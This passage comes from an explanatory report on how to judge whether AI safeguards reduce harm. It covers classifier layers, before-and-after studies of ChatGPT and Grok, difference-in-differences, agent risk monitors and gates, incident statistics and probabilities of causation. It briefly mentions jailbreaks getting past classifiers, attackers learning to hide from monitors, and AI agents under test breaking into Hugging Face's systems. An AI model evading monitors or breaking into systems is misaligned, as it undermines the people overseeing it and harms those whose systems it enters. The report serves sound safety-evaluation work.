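Mahato planned to repeat the test with a model from another provider, but the hosting service could not find the model, and the study's rules didn't allow a replacement. The results apply only to the controllers Mahato tested and don't show how well production classifiers such as Anthropic's would perform. The experiments measured how systems responded to prompts, not whether the safeguards reduced biological risk.

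It is also unclear whether the controllers removed dangerous content when they edited an answer. Mahato tested whether language models could check this by judging several qualities of an edited answer at once. The models correctly identified the direction of a change in only 36.1% to 59.4% of cases. The study's threshold was 90%, so Mahato made no claim about the content that remained.

A follow-up on these checkers used a factorial design and found that the benefit of asking for ratings on an ordered scale clearly depended on how many qualities the checker judged at once. The scale improved accuracy by 4.3 points when the checker judged all the qualities together, and by 16.0 points when it judged one at a time. Someone who tested the scale only with joint judgements would have missed most of its benefit.

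### What can an evaluator claim about the whole system?

An evaluator who cannot separate the layers can still report what the complete system did. Opus 4.5 with the rule-based controller, for example, stopped all 47 dual-use prompts and 21 of the 47 benign ones. To claim that the safeguards together caused a reduction, the evaluator also needs to compare the system with a version of the model that has no safeguards. Outsiders usually need the developer's help to get access to such a version.

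The claim should also name the provider's service and the date. Mahato notes that the provider's effect needs testing under later policies before anyone treats it as stable. If the provider began refusing less, the two Opus systems could become much less selective without any change to their controllers.

If an evaluator knows only that two layers each miss 10% of the same set of attacks, the share that gets past both could be anything from 0% to 10%. The evaluator can therefore claim that the system misses at most 10% of those attacks, provided that neither layer makes the other less effective. Claiming 1% would require evidence that the misses are independent, and the most direct evidence is a count of the attacks that got past both.

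## Can records from deployed systems show an effect?

Usage logs, user reports, counts by outside researchers and incident databases record what happens after a safety measure is deployed. Unlike most tests, they describe real users and real attackers. But they show only what happened with the measure in force, so analysts have to estimate what would have happened without it to determine its effect. Several standard methods do this without a planned experiment, but each relies on an assumption that often fails for AI.

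### Before and after

The simplest method is to compare recorded harm before and after a measure was introduced. This assumes that without the measure, recorded harm would have stayed the same or continued its earlier trend. A long series of records helps because the analyst can see that trend and check whether recorded harm departed from it when the measure was introduced.

For example, *It Takes a Forum* (2026) counted how often people on six Reddit forums mentioned commercial apps that turn ordinary photos into fake nudes. Mentions of one app dwindled after a change in terms of service in October 2025. The change may have caused this, but promoters may also have moved to other websites. Fewer mentions also don't necessarily mean fewer fake nudes.

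The assumption is especially likely to fail for AI. A developer may release a new model, a new filter and a new price in the same month, while millions of people join and attackers share new tricks. A time series for the whole service combines the effects of all these changes.

### ChatGPT and people in distress

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5, to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that answers falling short of its guidelines became 65% to 80% less common. The account contains three kinds of evidence:

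| Topic | Fall in undesired answers in real traffic, compared with GPT-5 in August | Fall in undesired answers as rated by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Undesired answers in an automated test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 73% → 8% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 23% → 9% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 42% | 50% → 3% |

The figures for real traffic are before-and-after comparisons, and OpenAI made other changes in those weeks. It expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks and sent some sensitive conversations to different models. It had begun testing this routing by late September, according to a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. OpenAI attributes the 65% fall for suicide and self-harm to the new model and "additional safeguards" together, so the figure does not measure the effect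 of retraining alone.

These conversations are also very rare. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and warns that small differences in how it measures such events can change the results significantly. Suppose a detector scans a million messages, of which 100 are real cases. It catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, so it flags about 1,080 messages. If the number of real cases halves, it still flags about 1,040. If the real cases stay the same but an update halves the false alarms, it flags about 580, so the problem seems to have shrunk by almost half.

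The automated test gives both models the same conversations, so changes in the users can't affect the comparison. However, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases where its existing models did badly. This favours any new model. Suppose two equally good models each fail 100 of 1,000 conversations, independently of each other. On a test made up of the old model's 100 failures, the new model would fail only about 10, an apparent improvement of 90%.

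This objection applies less to OpenAI's older tests. On two self-harm tests that predate the August model's release, failures fell by a little under half, from 12.6% to 6.7% and from 19.5% to 11.0%. On the new tests, failures fell by about 90% for mental health and 95% for emotional reliance. Selection may explain only part of this difference, because the tests cover different topics.

All the evidence suggests improvement, so ChatGPT's answers probably did get better. The size of the improvement is less certain, and the clinicians' ratings can't establish it because the baseline was an older model. OpenAI also measured what ChatGPT wrote, not what happened to users. To estimate the effect on suicide or psychosis, researchers would need data on users' health and a comparison group.

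### The limits on Grok's image editing

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly, so outsiders could count them. On 31 December, Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the next nine.

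X restricted image generation to paying subscribers on 8 or 9 January, depending on the source. In mid-January, it announced that Grok's account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that 53% of a sample of Grok's images from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal attire. By 13–14 January, the share was below 10%, a relative reduction of at least 81%.

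This looks like a large effect, but several things could have contributed to it:

- The surge followed a single post by a famous person, and such crazes often fade by themselves. Measuring a share of all images corrects for a general decline in image generation, but not for a loss of interest in this kind of image.
- Verified users made 22% of the images before the restriction to subscribers and nearly all of them afterwards. Paying users may ask for different things.
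- Musk had threatened users who made illegal content with consequences, several governments had opened investigations, and Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok.

AI Forensics measured the low share at about the time of X's announcement or slightly before it. If a filter was responsible, X must have switched it on before the announcement, as AI Forensics believes it did.

Grok's responses to individual requests are better evidence for a filter. Conger and colleagues report that after the announcement, Grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis, though it still made images of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. A loss of interest among users cannot explain why Grok stopped fulfilling the same kind of request. The filter therefore probably reduced the number of such images on X, but the counts do not show by how much.

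The restrictions did not apply to Grok's separate app and website. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok soon after the announcement, and the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. Nobody had a matching count from before the restrictions, so we can't tell how much of this activity had moved there from X. The fall on X can be treated as the largest possible fall in Grok's sexualised images overall only if use of the app and website did not also decline.

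Counts compared over time also need to use the same definition of what is counted. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) cites a researcher's estimate of 6,700 images an hour, or about 160,000 a day. Conger and colleagues estimate about 200,000 a day, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimates about 270,000. The estimates cover different days, and the Center also counted images of men and children. An analyst who used the highest estimate for "before" and the lowest for "after" would find a 40% fall even if nothing had changed.

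Outsiders also need access to the data. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into such images.

### Difference-in-differences

A comparison group that the measure does not affect can show what else was changing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI company introduces identity checks in country A but not in country B, and counts confirmed cases of misuse per 100,000 users:

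| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (identity checks) | 40 | 36 | −4 |
| Country B (no checks) | 30 | 39 | +9 |

A before-and-after comparison in country A gives a reduction of 4. But misuse rose by 9 in country B, perhaps because a new model made it easier. If it would have risen by 9 in country A too, the rate there would have reached 49 without the checks. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

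(36 − 40) − (39 − 30) = −13

This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two countries' rates would have changed by the same amount without the measure, though they can start at different levels. Researchers call this assumption parallel trends. They can check whether the rates moved together in earlier months, but not whether they would have kept doing so.

The result also depends on whether we assume that, without the checks, misuse in country A would have risen by the same number of cases per 100,000 users as in country B or by the same percentage. Misuse in country B rose by 30%. If misuse in country A would also have risen by 30%, it would have reached 52 cases per 100,000 users instead of 49, and the checks prevented 16 cases per 100,000 instead of 13. The data from these two periods can't show which assumption is right.

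Companies rarely choose at random where to introduce a measure. If the company chose country A because misuse was rising quickly there, the rate would have passed 49 without the checks, so 13 is too low. If it reacted to a brief spike, the rate would have fallen anyway, so 13 is too high.

A measure can also affect the comparison group. Suppose the two countries have equally many users, and 3 of the 9 extra cases in country B came from people who had used a virtual private network to avoid the checks in country A. The background rise was only 6, so the rate in A would have reached 46 without the checks, which lowered it by 10. But 3 of those 10 cases moved to country B and were not prevented, so the net reduction is 7, not 13. The study of Italy's ChatGPT ban, which compared Italian programmers with Austrian and French ones, would have had a similar problem if the ban had changed how people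 worked in Austria and France.

Rules and parental controls that apply only to under-18s allow a natural comparison with 18-year-olds who use the same model without them. But a 17-year-old who claims to be 18 moves into the comparison group, and any harm that follows makes the measure look more effective than it is.

### Synthetic controls and a law on deepfakes

When no single unaffected group closely matches the affected one, a synthetic control can combine several. It is a weighted average of unaffected groups, with weights chosen to match the affected group as closely as possible before the measure. Suppose the affected forum had 100 posts a week before the measure, and two unaffected forums had 80 and 130. Weighting the smaller forum at 60% and the larger at 40% also gives 100. If the unaffected forums later have 90 and 120 posts a week, the same weights give 102. If the affected forum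 then has 150, the estimated effect is 48 additional posts a week. Real studies match the groups over many weeks.

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) used this method to study the TAKE IT DOWN Act. This American law bans publishing intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them. The House of Representatives passed it on 28 April 2025. A week later MrDeepfakes, a large website for such images, shut down.

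Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro compared sections of three other websites that contained fake sexual images or requests for them with other pornographic sections of the same websites. They followed them for 23 weeks after the vote:

| Section | Posts per week above or below the synthetic control | Rank in the placebo test |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | +737.1 | 1 of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated | +102.7 | 1 of 51 |
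| Website B, fakes | +17.0 | 23 of 43 |
| Website B, celebrities | −64.8 | 8 of 48 |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294.2 | 1 of 10 |

In the placebo test, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro repeated the analysis as if the law had targeted each of the other sections, then ranked the sections by how much worse the match became after the vote. If the law had no effect, the targeted section would rank first by chance about 2% of the time among 51 sections and 10% of the time among ten. They still mark the 4chan result as significant because 10% is the lowest figure possible with ten sections, but that limit of the test doesn't make the evidence stronger.

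Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the events moved activity to other websites instead of suppressing it. But their study can't separate the law's effect from the shutdown's, and 4chan was also offline from 14 to 25 April, just before the vote. On Website A, the number of posts had already begun to diverge from the synthetic control in mid-March. When the researchers moved the start of the analysis to 16 March, a deadline under a British online safety law, the average gap was similar, at 762.7 posts a week. Users may have anticipated the American law, reacted to the British one, or responded to something else.

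Better image generators are an obvious possible cause of the rise. They would increase the number of AI-generated images but not necessarily posts in the other sections, so the synthetic control would not account for this growth. The size of the rise also suggests that displacement was not the main cause. MrDeepfakes averaged roughly 130 posts a week (48,734 over about seven years), while weekly posts on Website A and in the AI section of Website B rose by about 840 in total. Unless MrDeepfakes was far busier than usual in its last months, its users could not account for most of the increase.

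The study does show that posting on these websites did not fall overall after the vote, though the law may still have slowed its growth. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sign that the websites were removing images during this period, so the results don't show what the law would do if it were strictly enforced.

### Staged rollouts

A developer can make its records much more informative by introducing a safeguard in stages, for instance to 10% of accounts in the first week, half in the second and everyone in the third. Accounts that don't have the safeguard yet are the comparison group. They use the same model in the same week, so a new release or a news story affects both groups.

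The comparison is fair only if the order of the rollout is unrelated to the accounts' risk. Choosing the order at random makes the rollout a randomised trial while some accounts are still waiting for the measure. If the developer starts with its most suspicious accounts, differences in risk confound the comparison.

Assigning the safeguard by organisation instead of by account makes it harder for attackers to switch to an account without it, but leaves fewer independent units to compare.

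The calculation can also go wrong if a safeguard improves over time. Suppose two groups each have 10 cases of misuse a month. A filter lowers this to 8 in its first month and, after retraining, to 4 in its second. Group 1 gets it in January and group 2 in February:

| | December | January | February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Group 2 | 10 | 10 | 8 |

From January to February, misuse falls by 2 in group 2 and by 4 in group 1. An analyst who uses group 1 as the comparison group gets −2 − (−4) = +2 and concludes that the filter increases misuse, even though it helps everyone. The analyst can avoid this mistake by comparing each group only with accounts that do not yet have the filter.

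### When better detection makes a measure look harmful

Records contain only the harm that somebody noticed:

recorded harm = actual harm × share detected

Suppose a company introduces a monitoring system that cuts misuse from 100 cases a month to 60 and raises the share it detects from 20% to 50%. Recorded cases rise by 50%, from 20 to 30, even though actual misuse falls by 40%. Recorded cases rise whenever the detection rate grows by a larger factor than misuse shrinks, which is common in AI because the same system often both detects and blocks misuse.

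Records can also make a monitor look more effective than it is. If attackers learn to hide from it, recorded cases will fall while actual misuse stays the same.

Developers can reduce the problem by running the new detector on old records, if they kept them. They can also have people review a random sample of conversations from both periods using the same rules, although finding very rare harms would require an enormous sample.

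Searching for past incidents can change the record considerably. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Developers then searched their records and disclosed incidents from earlier months. They were tightening their controls during the same period, so a chart of incidents by date of disclosure would show a jump just as the new controls arrived.

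Counting incidents by the date they were disclosed could mislead. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there were 5 incidents a month in April, May and June, and developers noticed and reported one each month. In August, new controls cut the number to 2, and a thorough search finds both of these and the 12 that everyone had missed. Monthly incidents then rise from 1 to 14 if counted by date of disclosure, but fall from 5 to 2 if counted by date of occurrence.

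Sorting incidents by when they happened is therefore better, but it does not remove the bias. Months that developers search more carefully will look worse than others. The latest months may also look better than they were, because people have had less time to discover what went wrong.

### What incident databases count

Public databases of AI incidents are also selective, since an event usually has to attract attention before anyone records it. In the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, an entry of 23 January 2026, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), covers about 3 million images. A separate entry of 3 February, *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026), followed an investigation in which Reuters reporters tested whether Grok still made such images.

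Both entries are dated after X limited Grok. Someone counting entries by date would find two incidents after the limits and might conclude that the limits had failed, although most of the images in the January entry predate them. The count would also give millions of images the same weight as a reporters' test.

Reporting can change for reasons unrelated to harm. Journalists look for more cases of a problem once it is news, and a law that requires companies to report incidents will increase the number of reports even if it makes systems safer. Harms that victims keep private may never appear in incident databases. Most of these databases don't record how often people used a system without incident, so nobody can calculate a rate of harm from them. The databases are much better for learning what kinds of harm occur than for measuring whether a safeguard made them rarer.

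### Predicting the effect of a change from logs

Developers also use logs to predict what a safeguard would do before they install it. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies this for AI agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions such as running commands. A monitor scores the risk of each action, and a gate allows or blocks it. The paper examines what an operator can learn from existing logs about replacing one of these parts, such as the gate.

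The method replays each logged run up to the first point where the new gate would have acted differently. If there is no such point, the log already contains the result. If the new gate would have ended the run, the operator has to state how to count that run, for example as a failed task with no further harm. If the gate would have refused one action and let the agent try again, the log can't show what the agent would have done next, because the action wasn't refused in the logged run.

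In that last case, the log gives only a range for the risk. Suppose a log has 1,000 runs. In 800 of them the new gate would never have acted, and 60 of those were harmful. In the other 200 it would have refused an action before any harm occurred. After the refusal, the agent might have done harm in none of these runs or in all of them, so the risk with the new gate is between 6% and 26%. A longer log of the same kind would not narrow the range.

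Zhao and colleagues tested two gates of this kind on an agent in an isolated computer environment, using a log of 7,200 runs. To narrow the ranges, they restored saved copies of the environment from just before each refusal and let the agent continue from there. They then compared the results with live tests of each gate:

| Share of runs with harm | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Range from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
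| Estimate with reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Live test | 28.8% | 16.5% |

They had decided in advance to approve a gate only if it kept harm to 25% or less and the agent still completed enough tasks. They could not decide on either gate from the log alone. With the reruns, they approved gate 2 and rejected gate 1, the same decisions they would have made from the live tests. If they had treated each refusal as the end of the run, they would have estimated gate 1's harm at 24.45%, just low enough to pass.

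It also matters whether the log records when the harm occurred. Without the timing, nobody can tell whether a gate would have stopped a harmful run before or after the harm. In one experiment with a gate that ends runs, Zhao and colleagues could certify that harm was at most 6.4% when the log recorded the timing, but only that it was at most 15.9% when the log did not.

The method assumes invariance, meaning that everything the operator does not replace, including the model, the tools and the users, behaves as it did in the log. It also assumes that the agent does not know about the change in advance. When the agent's instructions mentioned the gate, the agent gave up on tasks more often than the log predicted. The effect of replacing the model itself is even harder to estimate, because almost everything afterwards can differ. A new model reproduced none of 99 logged runs, so the old log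 could not be used to estimate its risk.

Zhao and colleagues used agents that were not trying to evade the gate. Invariance is much less believable for a safeguard against misuse, because attackers respond to a refusal by changing their requests or moving to another model. An operator can restore a saved computer environment and run it again, but can't do the same with a person. For misuse, the operator therefore needs a staged rollout or a trial with people to settle the part of the range that reruns would otherwise settle.

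## What can be learned from one incident, or from none?

An incident, or a few months without one, could occur by chance whether or not a safeguard works, so neither is proof either way. To weigh such a record, we have to compare how probable it would be if the safeguard worked with how probable it would be if the safeguard did nothing.

### Counting incidents

Suppose a service has had one serious incident a month on average, and a new safeguard cuts this to 0.2 a month if it works. Over two months, we would expect 0.4 incidents if it works and 2 if it does nothing. If incidents occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance of exactly k incidents when we expect m is:

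P(k) = mᵏ × e⁻ᵐ / k!

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the record if the safeguard works, divided by its probability if the safeguard does nothing.

| Incidents in two months | Probability if it does nothing | Probability if it works | Likelihood ratio | Belief that it works, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% | 67.0% | 4.95 | 83% |
| 1 | 27.1% | 26.8% | 0.99 | 50% |
| 2 | 27.1% | 5.4% | 0.20 | 17% |
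| 3 | 18.0% | 0.7% | 0.04 | 4% |

One incident in two months is almost no evidence either way, because each month of observation multiplies the likelihood ratio in favour of the safeguard by about 2.2 and each incident divides it by 5. Two months without an incident would favour the safeguard by about 5 to 1, and two incidents in that time would count against it by about as much.

The last column comes from Bayes' rule:

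odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Someone who thought the safeguard had a 50% chance of working starts with odds of 1 to 1, and two months without an incident raise them to about 5 to 1, or 83%. A sceptic who started at 10% would reach about 35% with the same evidence. They would still differ on how likely the safeguard is to work, even though they agree on how strong the evidence is.

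The ratio compares only two explanations. If attackers happened to lose interest when the developer installed the safeguard, the two months would probably pass without an incident even if the safeguard did nothing. A record with no incidents is also weak evidence if the developer would not have noticed one.

Incidents that share a cause are weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones. Suppose someone publishes a jailbreak and five people use it in the same week. Treating these as five independent incidents gives odds of about 630 to 1 against the safeguard. If we treat them as a single event, the ratio is 0.99 again. The second figure is probably closer to the truth, although the five incidents did five times the damage of one.

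### Harms expected once a century

Quiet years are very weak evidence about whether a measure prevents a harm that would be rare anyway. Suppose a disaster happens once per century on average without the measure and once per 500 years with it. Ten quiet years are then about 1.08 times as likely with the measure as without it, which raises a 50% belief that the measure works to 52%. It would take about 200 quiet years to give the same 5 to 1 evidence as the two quiet months above. By the rule of three, even 30 quiet years would not rule out a rate of one disaster per decade.

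A disaster would be much stronger evidence than a quiet period. If one happened during those ten years, the belief that the measure works would fall from 50% to about 18%. But nobody wants to evaluate a measure by waiting for a disaster, so confidence in it has to come mostly from other evidence.

Pooling records can help if the harm is local to each company. Twenty similar companies with independent risks collect 200 company-years of data in a decade. Pooling doesn't work for a catastrophe that would affect them all at once.

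### Would this attack have succeeded anyway?

After an incident, investigators may ask whether the measure made a difference in that case. Courts ask the same kind of question when they apply the "but for" test. *Causation, Truth, and the Law* (2008) gives the example of a person who developed cancer after exposure to TCE, an industrial solvent. A higher cancer rate among exposed people does not establish whether the exposure caused this person's cancer, because that is a claim about one individual.

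Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out what data on groups can establish about individual cases. They define the probability of necessity as the chance that an outcome would not have happened without a certain cause, given that both occurred. For a safeguard, two probabilities of this kind are useful:

- The probability of prevention is the chance that an attack which failed against the safeguard would have succeeded without it.
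- The probability that a harm would have happened anyway is the chance that an attack which got past the safeguard would also have succeeded without it.

In Anthropic's test of its Constitutional Classifiers, 86% of generated attacks succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. Out of 1,000 such attacks, that is 860 successes without the safeguard and 44 with it. These totals do not reveal how many attacks would have succeeded both times. Here are the two extreme possibilities:

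| What each attack would do | Greatest overlap | No overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Succeed with or without the safeguard | 44 | 0 |
| Succeed only without it | 816 | 860 |
| Succeed only with it | 0 | 44 |
| Fail both times | 140 | 96 |

In both columns, 956 attacks fail against the safeguard. The safeguard prevented 816 of them from succeeding in the first column and 860 in the second, so the probability that it prevented a given failed attack from succeeding is between 85% and 90%. All 44 attacks that got through would have succeeded without the safeguard in the first column, and none would have in the second, so the probability that a given successful attack would have succeeded anyway could be anything from 0 to 1.

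More generally, let a be the success rate without the safeguard and b the lower rate with it. Tian and Pearl's bounds then become:

(a − b) / (1 − b) ≤ probability of prevention ≤ min(a, 1 − b) / (1 − b)

max(0, a + b − 1) / b ≤ probability it would have happened anyway ≤ 1

The second range is so wide because few attacks get past the safeguard. All 44 that do could be among the 140 that fail without it. If 200 attacks had got past the safeguard, at least 60 of them would have had to be among the 860 that succeed without it, so the lower bound would be 30%.

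Tian and Pearl proved that nobody can narrow these bounds without adding data or assumptions. The bounds require an unconfounded comparison, which testers get here by running the same attacks with and without the safeguard. The bounds apply to an attack picked at random from the test, and could be quite wrong for an attack by an unusually skilled person.

Additional knowledge can help. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that even partial knowledge of the causal structure can tighten the bounds. For instance, suppose the 1,000 attacks are of two kinds:

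| Kind of attack | Number | Successes without the safeguard | Successes with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 800 | 800 | 24 |
| Elaborate | 200 | 60 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 860 | 44 |

Every simple attack succeeds without the safeguard, so the 24 that got past it would have succeeded anyway. The other 20 successful attacks might or might not have. The probability that a successful attack would have succeeded without the safeguard is now between 55% and 100%, although the overall success rates are the same as before.

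### When a measure causes a harm

The "no overlap" column is possible only if the safeguard makes 44 attacks succeed that would otherwise have failed. Monotonicity is the assumption that a measure never causes a harm that would not have occurred without it. Under that assumption, only the first column is possible, so the probability of prevention is exactly 85.4%, and every attack that got through would also have succeeded without the safeguard.

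Monotonicity, the assumption that a safety measure never causes harm that would not have happened without it, is often reasonable for a single chatbot answer. A classifier that can only block an answer the model has already written cannot make that answer more harmful. The assumption is less certain for refusal training, which changes how the model responds to every request and might make it answer a harmful request that it previously misunderstood.

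Monotonicity, the assumption that a measure never causes a harm that would not otherwise have happened, is much harder to defend once people react. A refusal may send an attacker to a more capable tool. A filter might block a nurse who needs to know how to treat a poisoning, or a programmer trying to fix a flaw before criminals find it. Staff may stop checking an AI agent's work because they trust its monitor. In each case, the measure could cause a harm even if it prevents many more.

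An average can hide such cases. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) gives an invented example of four patients who each need two treatment decisions. Choosing surgery both times gives the highest total benefit, 30 points, but half of the surgeries leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Choosing medication for the second decision lowers the total by only one point and cuts the rate of harm to a quarter.

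To estimate how often a treatment harms someone, Li and colleagues need to know how each person's outcome with the treatment is related to their outcome without it, which nobody can observe. They assume a correlation between the two outcomes and recommend repeating the analysis with a range of plausible values. An evaluator could do the same for a safeguard by reporting how the conclusions change if the safeguard causes harm in 0%, 1% or 4% of cases.

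Tian and Pearl also derive a partial check on monotonicity, the assumption that a safeguard never causes harm. If the assumption holds, the harm rate in a population where only some people have the safeguard must be between the rate if everyone had it and the rate if no one did. Suppose a trial finds harm rates of 2% with the safeguard and 6% without it, but records from a population with partial coverage show a rate of only 1%. Then either the safeguard sometimes causes harm or the trial participants were unlike the wider population. A rate between 2% and 6% would pass the check but not prove monotonicity.

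### When a second cause stood ready

Asking what would have happened without a cause can give a strange answer when another cause was about to produce the same harm. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, imagine a soldier at the Somme who is killed by machine-gun fire ten seconds before an artillery shell explodes in his trench. The bullet clearly killed him, even if the shell would have killed him seconds later. When one cause acts first and keeps another from producing the harm, this is called preemption.

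Preemption is likely in AI misuse because people can often use several models. Suppose a criminal gets working malware from one chatbot but would have got it from another an hour later. The first chatbot contributed to the attack, and an investigator needs to know that to explain how the criminal succeeded. But the attack would have happened without that chatbot, and a developer needs to know this to estimate how much a better safeguard would have reduced the risk.

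If a classifier blocks a request that the model would have refused anyway, the block prevents no harm. A log of blocked requests therefore cannot show how many harms the classifier prevented.

Greenland and Robins apply this distinction to disease. They call a case an excess case if it would not have occurred by a certain date without the exposure. An etiologic case is one the exposure contributed to, even if it only made the disease appear sooner. Etiologic cases therefore include all excess cases and possibly many others.

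In their example, radiation from a weapons test exposes a group of soldiers, and 24 of them develop leukaemia within 20 years. Without the exposure, 18 would have. The excess fraction is therefore 6 out of 24, or 25%. But two very different processes could have produced these numbers:

- The radiation may have caused six cases and had no effect on the other 18. The etiologic fraction is then also 25%.
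- The radiation may have made all 24 cases appear five years earlier. Six of them would otherwise have appeared after the 20-year period, but the radiation harmed all 24 people, so the etiologic fraction is 100%.

A larger study could not distinguish these possibilities without knowledge of how radiation causes leukaemia. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives a simpler example with two exposed people and their unexposed twins. One exposed person dies early, and that person's twin dies later but still within the study period. The other pair survives. One person in each group has died by the end, so the relative risk is 1, yet the exposure caused the only death in the exposed group.

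The same problem applies to safeguards in reverse, because lacking a safeguard is like having a harmful exposure. If a filter lowers incidents from 24 to 18 in a year, it may have prevented six entirely or delayed all 24. Greenland and Robins suggest measuring the change in timing directly when timing matters. For a safeguard, this would mean reporting the average delay as well as the number of incidents by the end of the year.

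### Does a doubled risk prove causation?

In civil cases, courts often require a claimant to show that the defendant's action more likely than not caused the harm. Some American courts have inferred causation from evidence that the action doubled the risk. *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a post on the lawyer's blog Schachtman Law, cites a 1982 case about a swine flu vaccine and Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. The court reasoned that if vaccination more than doubled the risk, there was a more than 50% chance that the vaccine had caused any given case among vaccinated people.

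The reasoning follows from Tian and Pearl's lower bound. If an exposure multiplies the risk by RR, then without confounding:

probability of necessity ≥ 1 − 1/RR

When RR is 2, the lower bound is 50%. Tian and Pearl call the courts' rule conservative because the true probability may be higher than this bound but not lower.

The dispute is about what follows when the risk has not doubled. The first edition of an American reference manual for judges, published in 1994, gave a relative risk above 2 as the threshold for concluding that an agent more likely than not caused a disease. According to Schachtman Law, the second edition took a more nuanced view. In the radiation example, the relative risk is 24/18, or 1.33, so all 24 soldiers would lose under a strict threshold, even if the radiation had harmed all of them by accelerating every case.

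According to Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, one of the most common errors expert witnesses make is to treat the attributable fraction as the probability of causation. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* also calls a version of this error a common fallacy, and notes that courts count an exposure as a cause if the harm would have happened later without it.

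Schachtman Law replies that Greenland's objections may be true, but that the person making a claim still has to prove it. If there is serious evidence that an exposure affects some people differently or acts after a delay, researchers can measure the relative risk in the relevant group. This is a reasonable argument about the burden of proof, but it doesn't justify treating a lower bound as an estimate.

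*Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking, takes the most defensible position. A relative risk above 2 puts the probability of causation above 50% if the person is typical of the people studied and no other evidence suggests otherwise. A relative risk below 2 leaves the question open.

A hypothetical lawsuit from Tian and Pearl shows how misleading a small relative risk can be. In a randomised trial, 16 of 1,000 people given a drug die, and 14 of 1,000 people not given it die. The relative risk is about 1.14, and the lower bound on the probability of necessity is only 12.5%. But among 2,000 other people who chose for themselves whether to take the drug, 2 of the 1,000 who took it died, and 28 of the 1,000 who did not take it died.

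The trial implies that 28 of these 2,000 people (1.4%) would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The non-users who died account for all 28 deaths, so both people who took the drug and died would have survived without it. The probability of necessity is therefore 100%. Tian and Pearl admit that they made up the numbers, which also leave out sampling error. Still, the example shows why investigators should combine trials with records of what people chose to do.

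The doubled-risk rule could also apply to a developer that left out a safeguard. At the rates in Anthropic's test, there is at least a 95% chance (1 − 4.4/86) that an attack that succeeded without the classifiers would have failed with them. This lower bound is the relative risk reduction, so a safeguard that more than halves the risk would more likely than not have prevented a typical harm that occurred without it.

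Both rates must measure the harm in question, whereas an attack test measures only harmful answers. In the earlier example, the filter closed one route to a poisoning but left another open, and the total risk fell from 28% to 20.8%. If a poisoning occurred without the filter, the chance that the filter would have prevented it is at least about 26%. That chance may be above 50%, but these figures can't establish that.

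A 50% threshold also works poorly when an injury has several possible causes, and *The social justice dilemma of liability allocation in medical damage* (2026) criticises it as arbitrary in such cases. If a criminal used one of three equally likely chatbots, each has only a one in three chance of being the source, so no developer would meet the threshold.

### Stand-ins for harms that have not happened

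When a harm has never occurred, researchers can measure a stand-in, an earlier or more common outcome that they expect to change along with the harm. Medical researchers call this a surrogate endpoint. Attack success rates stand in for misuse, and bad behaviour in invented situations stands in for a disaster caused by an AI system.

A well-known warning about stand-in measures comes from heart medicine. A heart attack can leave the heart prone to extra beats. Doctors worried about these because, as *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains, they can develop into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that can kill. Drugs that suppressed the extra beats therefore seemed likely to save lives.

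The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing this idea in 1987. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that researchers assigned 755 heart attack survivors with frequent extra beats to one of two drugs, encainide or flecainide, and 743 to a placebo. They stopped this part of the trial after patients had taken part for ten months on average:

| Outcome | Risk with the drugs compared with placebo | 95% confidence interval |
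|---|---|---|
| Death from a disturbed heart rhythm | 3.6 times as high | 1.7 to 7.9 |
| Death from any cause | 2.5 times as high | 1.6 to 4.5 |

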